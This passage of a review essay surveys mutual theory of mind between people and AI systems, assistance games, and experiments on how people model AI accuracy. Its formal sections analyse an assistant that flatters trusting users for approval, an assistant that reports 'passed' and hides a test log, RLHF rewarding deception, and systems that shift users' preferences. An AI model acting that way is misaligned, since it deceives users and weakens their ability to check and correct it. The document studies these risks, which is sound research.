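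Ashktorab and colleagues, some of whom also wrote the design fictions, propose a definition of mutual theory of mind for both fields. Under this definition, each party has an explicit model of the other's knowledge, skills, beliefs and goals, including a second-order model, and can see and update the other's model. For example, a user might move a slider marked "Python skill" to correct what the system has inferred.

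This is stricter than Wang and Goel's version, and it fits the machine better than the person because a system can store its user model as text, but nobody can read a person's mental model directly. The programmer also edits only a record when she moves the slider, whereas the assistant changes what she believes when it updates her model of it, so she has more reason to want to know how and why.

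A related proposal comes from interpretability, the study of how AI systems arrive at their outputs. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) calls for AI that models its user to help the user build an accurate model of the AI, as a teacher fits an explanation to a pupil.

Pafla, Hancock and colleagues argue in *The Need for a Common Ground* (2024) that both fields overlook an earlier problem. They say that people partly create categories of objects and mental states together, through use and negotiation, whereas researchers tend to treat these categories as already existing in the world for a system to detect. Someone who has never come across a smartphone can look at one without recognizing what it is, and an AI system that takes no part in human social life would be in much the same position. Suppose the programmer uses "refund" for money returned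 to a card, while the shop's accountants also include store credit. The assistant could model her meaning perfectly and still write code that the accountants reject.

Pafla and colleagues therefore want shared meanings to emerge from interaction instead of having designers fix them in advance. They cite a game in which players could not send messages and could only move around a grid. The successful players found ways to use their movements as signals.

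The argument is philosophical, and Pafla and colleagues do not test it. It probably overstates the problem for language models, which learn from a vast record of people using words and arguing about them. It is more convincing for local meanings missing from that record, such as one company's definition of a refund. Pafla and colleagues also want to weaken the idea of ground truth without abolishing it, which seems right here because the code is either correct or not once the accountants have agreed on a definition.

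Wang's later work supports some of these doubts. For *Situated, Dynamic, and Subjective* (2026), Wang, Lee and colleagues ran 13 design sessions, each with an engineer and a designer who work on AI products. The pairs redesigned AI systems that had misread someone's state of mind. Wang and colleagues concluded that a separate component for inferring mental states is unlikely to suit everyday products, because mental states change from moment to moment and depend on the person and the social setting. They recommend spreading the ability across a product's existing functions, so that the system keeps adjusting as people use it. These conclusions rest on the informed opinions of people who would have to build such products, but the products they discussed were imagined.

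### Does the framework need a machine with a mind?

The phrase "mutual theory of mind" suggests that there are two minds. Yin, Zahmat Doost and colleagues (2025), in *When Researchers Say Mental Model/Theory of Mind of AI*, object that researchers observe behavioural prediction in AI systems, without the lived experience behind people's understanding of one another. A defender can reply that the framework needs only prediction. Street (2024), in *LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment*, offers another reply, drawn from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we are justified in ascribing beliefs and desires to a system to the extent that this helps us explain and predict it. Street adds that language models differ so much from people that ascribing beliefs and desires to them may give users false expectations.

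The objection is harder to answer where it concerns users. The framework asks them to form second-order models such as "the AI knows that I think it's sad news", and as Street points out, someone who thinks this has already credited the AI with a mind. According to Fabes, Martin and colleagues (2026) in *The AI Side of the Human-AI Companion Relationship*, this can lead users of AI companions to infer a mutual relationship from their correct observation that the companion responds and adapts to them, although no "self" persists in the system between prompts.

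Changing the terminology might not help much. In *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?*, Yan, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) had language models play users with different characteristics and counted the messages that treated the assistant as having a mind. Describing the user as anxious about attachment raised the share of such messages by 13.4 percentage points, but the assistant's social style barely affected it. The results depended heavily on which model played the user, so they are only a guide to what researchers should test with people.

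A second-order model doesn't have to attribute a mind to the assistant, however. The programmer can think "its notes list me as a beginner", which is accurate and enough for her to correct the error. Designers can encourage this by showing her the note. They also have some control over how an assistant presents itself. In the simulations by Yan and colleagues, assistants instructed to be sycophantic more often presented themselves as having minds.

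Yin and colleagues make a more practical objection: people and AI systems can adapt to each other without a machine theory of mind. They cite an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, based on the cooking game Overcooked, in which giving the agent a theory of mind made no significant difference to team performance. They argue that researchers should study how people and AI systems change each other's behaviour instead of giving the systems psychological tests in isolation. Much of their case against machine understanding concerns language models from 2023 and 2024, but this recommendation doesn't depend on that case.

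Yin and colleagues endorse Wang and Goel's framework as a way to study mutual adaptation, so the disagreement between them is smaller than it seems. The remaining question is whether adaptation works better when the system represents something about the person. An assistant could simply shorten its replies whenever the user's messages get shorter. This would suit an expert, but a confused user who had run out of things to ask would get less help when she needed more. An assistant that represented what each user knew could treat these two users differently. Whether this improves joint work is an empirical question that one experiment with one kind of agent can't settle.

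### How many levels are enough?

An assistant has a second-order model when it models the programmer's model of it. The programmer could model that model in turn, and so on indefinitely. In practice, designers can stop adding levels when another would no longer change what either party does.

*What Do You Think I Think?* (Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni, 2026) describes a system that limits how deeply it nests models of minds. A person teaches a software learner a rule for sorting cards into two bins, such as red cards in one and blue cards in the other. The learner tracks which rules are still possible and what the teacher probably thinks the learner believes. The nesting ends there because the innermost model contains only beliefs about rules. The researchers did not build a learner that modelled only the teacher's beliefs about the rule. The teacher already knows the rule, so such a learner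 would have behaved just like one with no model of the teacher. The number of levels worth having therefore depends on the task.

Reasoning through more levels of mental states can help in competition. Street describes simulated negotiators that scored higher with each additional level of reasoning about the other side, up to five. Street counts every mental state in the chain, so "I think you believe that she knows" has three, and most people can follow about five. A system that used more could reason in ways that people would find difficult or impossible to follow. Cooperating partners have less need for extra levels because they can tell each other what they think.

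### Risks of an accurate model

Some of the risks that Street describes come from poor models of the user. An assistant with access to email might mistake a user's annoyance with her boss for a wish to resign, and send a resignation letter. Better inference would reduce this risk, but Street also describes harms that an accurate model makes possible.

| Use of the model | Benefit | Risk even if the model is accurate |
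|---|---|---|
| Working out a goal | A request for help with a tax return gets the right kind of help | The system helps a user who wants to harm someone |
| Adapting an answer | A learner gets an explanation at the right level | A user who cannot check the answer gets a worse one |
| Responding to feelings | A distressed user gets a sympathetic reply | The user reveals too much or comes to depend on the system |
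| Negotiating | The system helps a group to agree | People without such a system get worse terms |

An accurate model can also make a system better at sycophancy. Street gives the example of a voter who wants to choose the best candidate for her community but prefers answers that don't challenge her political biases. *A Survey of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Nguyen, 2025) also lists invasion of privacy as a risk. *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (2024), a study in which GPT-4 outperformed the average adult, warns of advanced persuasion, manipulation and exploitation.

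These are mostly arguments about what could happen, and some rely on analogies with people. For example, Street notes that children who lead groups of bullies tend to be better at theory of mind than their followers and victims. Street also calls for research on whether language models already adapt their answers to what they infer about a user's state of mind, and when doing so is harmful.

Designers who follow the framework can let users see and correct the system's model of them, which should help with errors. It helps less when the system's operator wants something that the user doesn't, as with advertising or feeds that maximise engagement. Ashktorab and colleagues concede that mutual theory of mind gives the AI an advantage in such cases. A user who corrects her profile may even become easier to influence, because the operator then has a more accurate description of her. She would also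 need to know what the system does with the profile and be able to forbid some uses.

### What would count against the framework

Much of the framework describes a process without predicting a result. Whatever happens in a conversation, one can say afterwards that each party's feedback shaped the other's interpretation. But the framework does imply several claims that experiments could refute:

- *Errors spread from one model to the other.* If researchers plant a mistake in the system's user model, users should develop a less accurate model of the system than a control group does. If they don't, the two models shape each other less than Wang and Goel suppose.
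- *Visible models get corrected.* Users who can read and edit what the system has inferred about them should end up with more accurate profiles and better results. The students who accepted wrong descriptions of their personalities are a reason for doubt.
- *Announcing a revision helps.* Users who hear about a change should predict the system's next responses better than users whose system changes silently.
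- *Second-order models improve joint work.* A system that also represents the user's model of it should be a better partner than one that represents only the user. Ashktorab and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have barely investigated this.

The card-sorting experiment by Callaghan and colleagues tested the claim about second-order models on a small scale, with thirty people each teaching three learners. The learner with a second-order model could remark that the teacher seemed to want it to know the rule was about shape, but that the rule could still be about fill. The other two learners had no such model and instead made an extra statement about their own uncertainty, one whenever the second-order model would have prompted a remark and the other at random.

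People chose more informative cards after the second-order learner's two-part feedback than they did with either of the other two learners. They also tended to finish in fewer moves, although the overall difference between the three learners was not statistically significant, and they took about the same time with each. They rated the second-order learner's feedback as more useful, at 3.62 against 3.14 for each of the others, but many said they could not tell the learners apart.

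There was less evidence that people understood the second-order learner better. They were not significantly more confident that they knew what it had learned. They tried to end the lesson too early slightly less often, but this difference was not significant either. They placed just as many unnecessary cards after it had learned the rule.

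## Formal models of an assistant that models its user

Formal models specify who knows what, what each party can do and what counts as success, so one can calculate whether a machine with more information about its user will help her more. The best-known is the assistance game, in which a person and a machine share a goal that only the person knows. Mutual modelling improves the outcome in that game. This result can change if the machine pursues something other than the user's benefit, if people don't behave as its model of them predicts, or if it can alter what they want.

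### A definition of machine theory of mind

Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, claims to give the first rigorous definition of machine theory of mind. First, a learning process f takes an agent a in an environment e and returns a model m of that agent, so f(a, e) = m. The model then takes an environment and returns a collection of "insights" o, so m(e) = o. An insight might be what the agent intends, feels or will probably do next.

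In the coding example, f turns the assistant's observations of the programmer into a user model. Given the current state of the project, the user model predicts, for example, that she will want to see the refund tests before she approves a change. In a second version of the definition, f depends only on the agent or class of agents, which keeps what the assistant has learned about the programmer separate from her present situation.

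Cuzzolin bases the definition on eight principles. For example, the observer should keep learning, seek evidence to settle ambiguities, and handle nested mental states. It should also start from its own way of thinking when it knows nothing about someone. This last principle is doubtful for a machine modelling a person, because Cuzzolin restricts it to agents similar enough to the observer, and Klein and colleagues expected guesses based on one's own thinking to fail between people and machines.

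The formula specifies the form of a user model but not its quality, so a system that returned the same wrong insights about everyone would fit it. It also leaves out what the observer does with the insights, so it fits both a tutor and a swindler. Determining whether a user model helps the user requires adding an objective.

### The assistance game

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes the assistance game, which it calls cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers people's goals from their actions, and the paper identifies two flaws in using it to build an assistant. First, a robot that watches people get coffee in the morning might learn to want coffee for itself, when it should learn to get coffee for them. Second, a person who makes coffee as efficiently as possible is a poor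 teacher, because she never shows the robot where she keeps the spare coffee.

In the assistance game, the person (H) and the robot (R, which can be any software agent) act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but only the person knows what earns it.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| θ | What the person wants | A quick patch or a full rewrite of the refund code |
| s | The state of the world, which both can see | The project's files |
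| aᴴ, aᴿ | The person's action and the robot's action | Her edit and the assistant's edit |
| R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) | The reward both receive | How well the result serves her |
| b(θ) | The probability the robot gives to each θ | 50% patch, 50% rewrite |

The person and the assistant do best by maximising the expected value of Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ; θ), the weighted sum of rewards over all time steps t. The number γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight.

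The robot learns about θ from the person's actions by Bayes' rule:

new b(θ) ∝ old b(θ) × P(aᴴ | s, θ)

The last term is the probability that someone who wanted θ would have done what she did. Suppose the programmer corrects a single line. If 80% of people who want a patch would do that, and 20% of people who want a rewrite would, the probability that she wants a patch rises from 0.5 to 0.8. The accuracy of the robot's inferences depends on these percentages, which are a model of how people behave.

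Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the best strategies need only the current state and b(θ), so the assistant can discard everything else about past interaction. The person's best action generally depends on b(θ) too, so she needs a second-order model. If she knows the assistant already expects a patch, she doesn't have to signal it.

### Why it pays to act informatively

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example in which a person and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. She goes first and can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot watches and then makes 90 of one item or 50 of each.

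If θ is 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each item is worth 1, so she would make two staples if she were working alone. If she does that here, a robot that expects her to act as if alone will infer that she prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, the robot will infer that she values them equally and make 50 of each, worth 50. The value of what she makes herself falls by 0.02, but the value of what the robot makes rises by 4.1.

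One of each, followed by 50 of each, is worth 51 in total, while two paperclips followed by 90 more are worth 92θ. She should therefore make one of each whenever θ is below 51/92 (about 0.55) and, by symmetry, above 41/92 (about 0.45). Working alone, she would do so only if θ were exactly 0.5.

Researchers call a person's actions *pedagogic* if the person chooses them to inform the robot, and they call a robot *pragmatic* if it interprets actions as pedagogic. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues found both kinds of behaviour in the solutions to larger games, using a method that does not require the person to be perfectly rational.

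A robot that takes people's actions too literally can leave them with no way to get what they want. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows this with building blocks. Two blocks are already stacked. The person wants either a wide shape, which needs two more blocks at the side, or a tall one, which needs one at the side and one on top. She places a block, then the robot places one.

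A literal robot assumes that she builds as if alone. It expects someone who wants the wide shape to always put her block at the side, and someone who wants the tall shape to do so half the time. If the robot initially gives the wide shape a probability of b, seeing a block at the side raises it to 2b/(1 + b). A probability of 0.2 rises only to 0.33, so the robot puts its own block on top and completes the tall shape. If she had put her block on top, the robot would have put its block at the side, also completing the tall shape. Whenever b is below one third, a person who wants the wide shape can't get it.

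A pragmatic robot reasons one level further. Someone who wants the tall shape has a reason to put her block on top, because even a literal robot would understand that, whereas it might misunderstand a block at the side. The pragmatic robot therefore takes a block at the side to mean the wide shape, so everyone can get the shape they want.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this extra level is enough in games where each goal has its own best first move and the person gives up nothing by making an informative move. Their proof does not cover games like the paperclip game, where the person gives up a little to inform the robot. They also assume that the person is almost perfectly rational. The advantage of the clearer move shrinks exponentially as the literal robot in this reasoning becomes more reliable, and real people might not act on such a small difference.

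### When people are not teaching

A pragmatic robot can misinterpret people who are just doing the task. Suppose 20% of people want a wide shape and 80% want a tall one, and the robot knows this. The share of people who get the shape they want depends on both the people and the robot.

| | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| People who build as if alone | 80% | 60% |
| People who teach | 80% | 100% |

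The figure is 60% because half the people who want the tall shape start at the side, and the pragmatic robot infers that they want the wide one.

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, proved that the same ranking holds in any game with a shared payoff, apart from possible ties. A literal robot is by definition the best partner for people who are not teaching, so a pragmatic robot, which expects teaching, can do no better with them. People who teach do at least as well with a literal robot as people who don't, and they do best with a pragmatic robot. The worst of the four combinations is therefore a pragmatic robot with a person who isn't teaching.

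They then tested both robot models on data from 60 people who had moved through a grid where some tile colours could lose them points. Some participants earned points only for their own moves. Others also earned points for a learner who would watch them, so they had a reason to teach. The literal robot did slightly better than the pragmatic one even with the second group, though that difference was not significant. Milli and Dragan found some evidence that this was because people differ in how much they teach, but having the robot estimate this for each person did not help. They also showed that a model that predicts people's actions better can produce worse inferences about their goals. An assistant that accurately predicts the programmer's next edit may therefore still be wrong about her goal.

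The participants thought they were teaching another person, so they might have behaved differently with a robot. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac also argue that a pragmatic robot gives people more control, whether or not its model of them is right. In the block example, the pragmatic robot does worse on average with people who aren't teaching, but it is the only one that ever builds the wide shape. A literal robot seems safer for people who will use it once, while daily users might learn the signals that make a pragmatic one better.

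### From small games to larger tasks

Most early assistance games had about ten possible goals. For *AssistanceZero* (2025), Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues built one in the video game Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, each a different arrangement of blocks. The person can see a plan of the house they are building together, but the assistant can't. The assistant learns to predict the person's actions and the rewards, and uses these predictions to plan its own moves.

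With a simulated person, the assistant reduced the number of blocks the person placed or broke from 200 to 158, while the share of the house they completed rose from 71% to 80%. Real participants also needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant, and they rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. The assistant could also learn from corrections. In one case it built walls too high, then removed the other extra blocks after the person broke one.

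Laidlaw and colleagues acknowledge that an assistant trained on an inaccurate model of people could perform poorly with real users, and they put considerable work into finding a suitable model. The standard assistance game assumes that both parties see the full state of the world. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) drops this assumption and defines an action as interfering if another action would have given the person a more informative view. A coding assistant that replaced a long test log with the word "passed" might be interfering in this sense.

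Choosing the reward is also difficult. Developers usually train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards responses that human raters prefer and can therefore reward deception when raters are fooled. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that assistance games remove the incentive to deceive because the reward depends on the person's real goal. In Minecraft, however, they could calculate the reward because they had the plan of each house. For the refund repair, the reward could come from a set of tests, as Laidlaw and colleagues suggest for coding in general, but tests can't measure whether the programmer understands the new code. Where nobody can write down what the user wants, developers may rely on her approval instead.

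### One user model, two objectives

An invented example shows what can happen when approval replaces user benefit as an assistant's objective. Suppose 90% of the assistant's users check its answers and 10% trust them without checking. The assistant can give a plain answer or an explained one, and its objective is the user's benefit.

| Benefit | Checkers (90%) | Trusting users (10%) | Average if everyone gets it |
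|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 1 | 0.6 | 0.96 |
| Explained answer | 0.9 | 1 | 0.91 |

An assistant that can't tell the two types of user apart should give everyone the plain answer, for an average of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.96. If it can tell them apart, it should explain its answers only to trusting users, which raises the average to 1.00, with all of the gain going to those users.

Now suppose the objective is approval, and the assistant can either tell the truth or flatter.

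| Approval | Checkers (90%) | Trusting users (10%) | Average if everyone gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 1 | 0.6 | 0.96 |
| Flattery | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |

Telling everyone the truth is the best single policy, and average approval is again 0.96. If the assistant can tell the types apart, the average again rises to 1.00, but this time because the assistant flatters the trusting 10%. If the truthful answer is the plain answer from the first table and flattery benefits nobody, users' average benefit falls from 0.96 to 0.90 while their approval rises. A later section covers research that tested a case of this kind by training language models on user feedback.

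The user model is identical in the two cases. Suppose b(t) is the share of users of type t and r(a, t) is the payoff from giving them answer a. Giving everyone the best single answer yields an average payoff of maxₐ Σ b(t) r(a, t). If the system can identify each user's type, it can choose the best answer for each, which yields Σ b(t) maxₐ r(a, t) and can never be lower. Better knowledge of users therefore never lowers the best achievable payoff, whatever the objective, but it can harm users when the objective is something other than their benefit.

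The checkers protect the trusting users as long as the assistant can't tell the two groups apart, because flattering everyone would lose the approval of the checkers, who make up 90% of users. Suppose the assistant classifies each user correctly with probability p. Recognising a trusting user adds 0.4 under either objective. Mistaking a checker for a trusting user subtracts 0.1 under the benefit objective, where the checker gets an unnecessary explanation, and 1 under the approval objective, where the checker gets flattery. Acting on the classification therefore raises the average score when p is above about 69% under the benefit objective and above about 96% under the approval objective. An assistant that was right about 80% of users would help the trusting ones under the benefit objective and still tell everyone the truth under the approval objective, but with accuracy above 96% the approval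 objective would lead it to flatter the users it classified as trusting. The exact thresholds come from invented numbers, but the approval threshold is higher because checkers object more to flattery than to an unnecessary explanation.

### When the system can change what the user wants

So far θ has been fixed. Even when preferences vary, formal guarantees tend to require that the assistant doesn't influence them. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) lets θ differ from round to round and gives learning procedures for both parties. Over many rounds, the pair's average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. Under a standard assumption in computer science, no efficient procedure can guarantee a larger share. The guarantee requires the person to follow a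 prescribed learning procedure, which real users won't do, and the whole sequence of preferences to be settled before play begins. The researchers prove fundamental limits on learning to assist well if preferences can respond to earlier rounds.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) includes this response in its model. The system's action aₜ affects both the next state of the world and the next θ, which here stands for anything that shapes how the person judges outcomes, including beliefs and emotions.

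In the main example, a system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. Bob currently values each step of this at −100, but would value it at +100 once converted. If the system scores each step by Bob's judgement at the time, its running total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three. Such a system will therefore convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

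No policy is best by the standards of both Bobs, so advocates of "maximise the user's preferences" have to say which preferences they mean. Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers and find a flaw in each.

| Which wants count | Problem |
|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | The system converts Bob if it plans far enough ahead |
| Those the person ends up with | Converting Bob pays even within a single step |
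| Those the person starts with | If Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist, the system keeps him one |
| Those the person would have had without the system | The system cannot help the person to develop better ones |
| Those at each moment, with no influence on how they develop | The system may be able to do almost nothing |
| Those at this moment, ignoring the future | The system may serve clickbait that costs it the user's trust |
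| One set that the designers consider correct | The designers have to choose it, and pursuing it can still lead the person away from it |
| Every set the person could come to have | The system may act only if none of them rates the result worse than inaction, which rules out any action in Bob's case |

An assistant that counts only a person's initial wants can steer them into a life they would dislike. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with a counterexample adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet but would dislike the life once he had it. Such an assistant would push him into poetry and keep him there.

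Some of these objectives resemble existing practice. Recommender systems that maximise engagement over time roughly match the first row, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Carroll and colleagues compare reinforcement learning from human feedback to the second row, because raters judge a response after it has affected them. The comparison is loose, but it helps explain sycophancy, since a response can earn a high rating by changing the rater's mind.

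The examples are deliberately simple, and they show that each objective can fail, but not how often. Carroll and colleagues point out that the numbers in Bob's case could also describe influence that most people would welcome, such as a course of lessons that a pupil hated at first and later valued. Designers therefore have to judge which kinds of influence are legitimate, or build systems that often do nothing. A more accurate user model would not remove this choice, because Carroll and colleagues already assume that the system knows every set of wants Bob could have and what would lead him from one to another.

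## Experiments on people's models of AI systems

A person who works with an AI system has to decide when to accept its output and when to do the work herself. Suppose a programmer's coding assistant is always right on 80% of her tasks and right 25% of the time on the rest, so it is 85% accurate overall. The programmer is 75% accurate on both kinds of task.

| What the programmer does | Accuracy of the pair |
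|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 85% |
| Takes over the fifth of tasks where the assistant is weak | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 95% |
| Takes over a random fifth | 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 83% |
| Takes over a fifth where the assistant is always right | 0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 80% |

If the user has an accurate model of the assistant, she adds ten percentage points to what it achieves alone, but a wrong model leads her to make the result worse. Taking over a task the assistant is weak at raises the chance of a correct result by 50 points, and taking over one it is strong at lowers that chance by 25. She therefore improves the overall result only if the assistant is weak at more than a third of the tasks she takes over.

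She can gain this much only because the assistant's errors are concentrated in one kind of task. If another assistant were 90% accurate on every kind of task, she would do best to accept everything, and the pair would stay at 90%. Someone who knows the less accurate assistant's weak spot can therefore do better with it than with the more accurate one.

### Which errors people can learn

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested how people learn where an AI fails. They hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to inspect objects on a simulated assembly line. An AI called Marvin recommended whether to label each object defective. A worker who accepted the recommendation gained 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 if it was wrong. Workers could instead press a button that gave the correct answer but earned them nothing. The researchers generated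 the rule for defects at random, so workers could earn money only by learning when Marvin was wrong. Each version of the game had 25 workers.

In one version, Marvin was wrong about every small circle and right about everything else. One worker soon learned to override it on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones. After several more mistakes, she worked out that colour did not matter. Most of her wrong decisions came before round 45. Workers in general moved closer to the best possible earnings as they played.

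Participants did better when Marvin's errors followed one simple pattern (such as red squares) than two (red squares and small circles). They generally did worse when the objects had more visible features, since there were more patterns to consider.

Bansal and colleagues also varied how consistent the errors were. In some versions, Marvin failed on 85% or 70% of the objects that fitted the pattern and never failed on the others. Workers' decisions improved over time in these versions, though they trusted Marvin less readily as its errors became less regular. In another version, Marvin failed on 85% of the objects that fitted the pattern and 15% of the rest, and the share of workers who made the right choice stayed close to 50%.

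The payoffs may partly explain this last result. Accepting makes money on average only if Marvin is right more than 80% of the time. On objects outside the pattern, it was right 85% of the time, so accepting earned an average of 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent, compared with 4 cents when it never failed there. Workers had little to gain from learning the pattern, and they might have tried harder if mistakes had cost less. The researchers also dropped the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to remove people who were not trying, which probably removed some who tried but failed to learn.

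*Navigating AI Errors* (2026), a human-factors study of how people learn to work with an imperfect AI, notes that little earlier research had compared error patterns. So there is little research to support Bansal and colleagues' advice that developers prefer systems whose errors are simple and consistent.

### What people expect before they have evidence

Marvin's users started with no idea what it could do, but people usually bring expectations to an AI system. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) measured these expectations with trivia questions. Each of 203 participants answered 16 sets of 12 questions on art history, video games, cities or mathematics. After each set, they estimated their own score and that of either another person or an AI system. The researchers chose language models whose accuracy in each topic was close to people's.

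A third of the participants never saw the true scores. On average, they expected another person to score 0.8 points higher than themselves and an AI system to score 3.0 points higher, which is a quarter of the questions in a set.

The other participants saw the true scores after every set. They made most of their adjustments to their estimates in the first four to six sets. By the end, they still rated an accurate AI about 0.6 points above an equally accurate person. For inaccurate partners, the difference was about 0.2 points.

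Participants also expected an AI's abilities to be more strongly correlated across topics than a person's. Those with an inaccurate AI lowered their estimates for all four topics after the first round, including mathematics and video games, where their first estimates had been too low. In the opening calculation, this would correspond to learning that the assistant was 85% accurate but not which fifth of the tasks to take over. Participants' slowness to learn the differences between topics may be partly reasonable, because sixteen sets give only four scores for each topic.

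People's estimates of another person's score followed their own performance fairly closely, but their estimates of the AI's score followed it much less. Klein and colleagues had warned that people's own thinking would be a poor guide to a machine, and these participants seem to have relied on it less when judging the AI. They instead assumed that the AI was generally competent, which was also wrong. MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people, even though we may expect them to* describes research by Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan on a related habit. People who have a friend who is fussy about grammar may assume that the friend also constructs sentences well, and they generalise about language models in a similar way.

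Overestimation also occurred in a cooperative word game. In *Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting* (Gero, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2020), 89 people guessed words from one-word hints given by an agent called WordBot. They played five or ten rounds and then answered questions about how they thought it worked. The researchers compared participants who had won at least the median number of rounds with those who had won fewer.

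| Statement about WordBot | Winners' agreement | Losers' agreement | What WordBot did |
|---|---|---|---|
| It adjusts hints to wrong guesses | 3.9 | 4.6 | Rarely |
| It remembers earlier rounds | 3.6 | 4.4 | Never |
| It gives many antonyms as hints | 3.5 | 4.6 | 11% of the time |

The winners had more accurate models on all three points, but the study does not show that their models helped them win. A player who thinks WordBot reacts to her guesses may waste some of them trying to steer it, but losing may also make a player's model less accurate, for example by leading her to look for hidden cleverness in bad hints. In a smaller study, 11 people thought aloud while they played. Some kept finding clever reasons for unhelpful hints, while others immediately blamed the agent and were slow to consider that they had misunderstood it.

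Players who played ten rounds did not answer more accurately than those who played five. Reading about WordBot's design might not have helped much either. WordBot could draw on a database with plenty of facts about Paris, but its hints for "paris" were "city", "usa" and "plant". Gero and colleagues concluded that an accurate mental model has to include how a system behaves as well as how its makers built it.

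### What people think a language model knows

A language model gives its users more information than Marvin or WordBot did, because it can explain its answers. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested whether people can judge from an explanation how likely the answer is to be right. In their experiments, 301 participants read questions with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The researchers compared these estimates with the probability the model assigned to each answer, a number users normally don't see.

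They measured *calibration*, which is how closely confidence matches accuracy, and *discrimination*, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. With perfect calibration, answers rated at 80% are right 80% of the time. Discrimination is measured as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, and rating at random would give 0.5.

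| Model | Discrimination from the model's own probabilities | Discrimination by people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.78 | 0.59 |

People's calibration was also worse than the models'. They generally overestimated the accuracy of GPT-3.5's and PaLM 2's answers to the multiple-choice questions.

In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and how certain they sounded. Longer explanations raised participants' confidence without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. Discrimination was 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". Participants did respond sensibly to such phrases. Calibration and discrimination improved when the researchers included only cases where the wording matched the model's own probability.

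However, people's decisions did not improve. Participants in the multiple-choice experiments also had to choose an answer themselves, and in 82% of cases they chose the model's. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. The models averaged about 50% on the full set, so people had identified questions where the model was less accurate than usual, but their own answers were even less accurate. The programmer in the opening calculation benefits from her mental model of the assistant because she is 75% accurate where it is 25% accurate. Knowing that an answer is probably wrong is of little use to someone who can't find a better one, ask an expert or leave the question open.

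The size of the overestimation probably doesn't carry over to current systems, because the models tested are old and the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were uncertain. Higher model accuracy alone would also narrow the calibration gap, since people who trust every answer are right more often when more of the answers are right. Poor discrimination could persist, because it depends on whether wrong answers look different from right ones.

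Matching the wording to the model's confidence works only if that confidence is a good guide to accuracy. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), a preregistered study of newer commercial models, found that they were overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest. An assistant that passed this confidence on to its users would mislead them most on hard tasks, where they most need a warning.

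### Does taking another's perspective help?

So far, an accurate mental model of an AI system has helped people decide when to override it. It may also help them ask better questions. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2025) analysed data from 667 people who solved problems alone and with AI. GPT-4o raised performance by 29 percentage points and Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, by 23. They estimated each person's ability to solve problems alone separately from their ability to solve them with AI, adjusting for problem difficulty.

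People who were better at inferring and adapting to others' perspectives did better with AI but not when working alone. This makes general intelligence an unlikely explanation, because it should help in both conditions. The quality of the AI's responses also varied with moment-to-moment changes in how much perspective-taking the same person showed. Stable differences between people, such as education, can't explain that variation.

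A plausible reason is that such people supply information the system lacks. A programmer who considers what the assistant can see will mention yesterday's decision about partial refunds before the omission causes an error. But perspective-taking is a general skill, and the finding does not show that people with more of it had more accurate beliefs about the AI. They may just write clearer requests. Riedl and Weidmann observed differences in this skill but did not train people in it, so it is also unclear whether teaching it would improve their results.

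### Practice, stated limits and explanations

The experiments used different tasks and measured people's models through bets, predicted scores, survey answers and probabilities, so their results give some guidance but no ranking of the ways to build an accurate model. This problem affects the field generally. The workshop proposal *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (Sanchez, Yun and colleagues, 2027) lists methods that range from interviews to free drawing and card sorting, and notes that each rests on different assumptions about what a mental model is.

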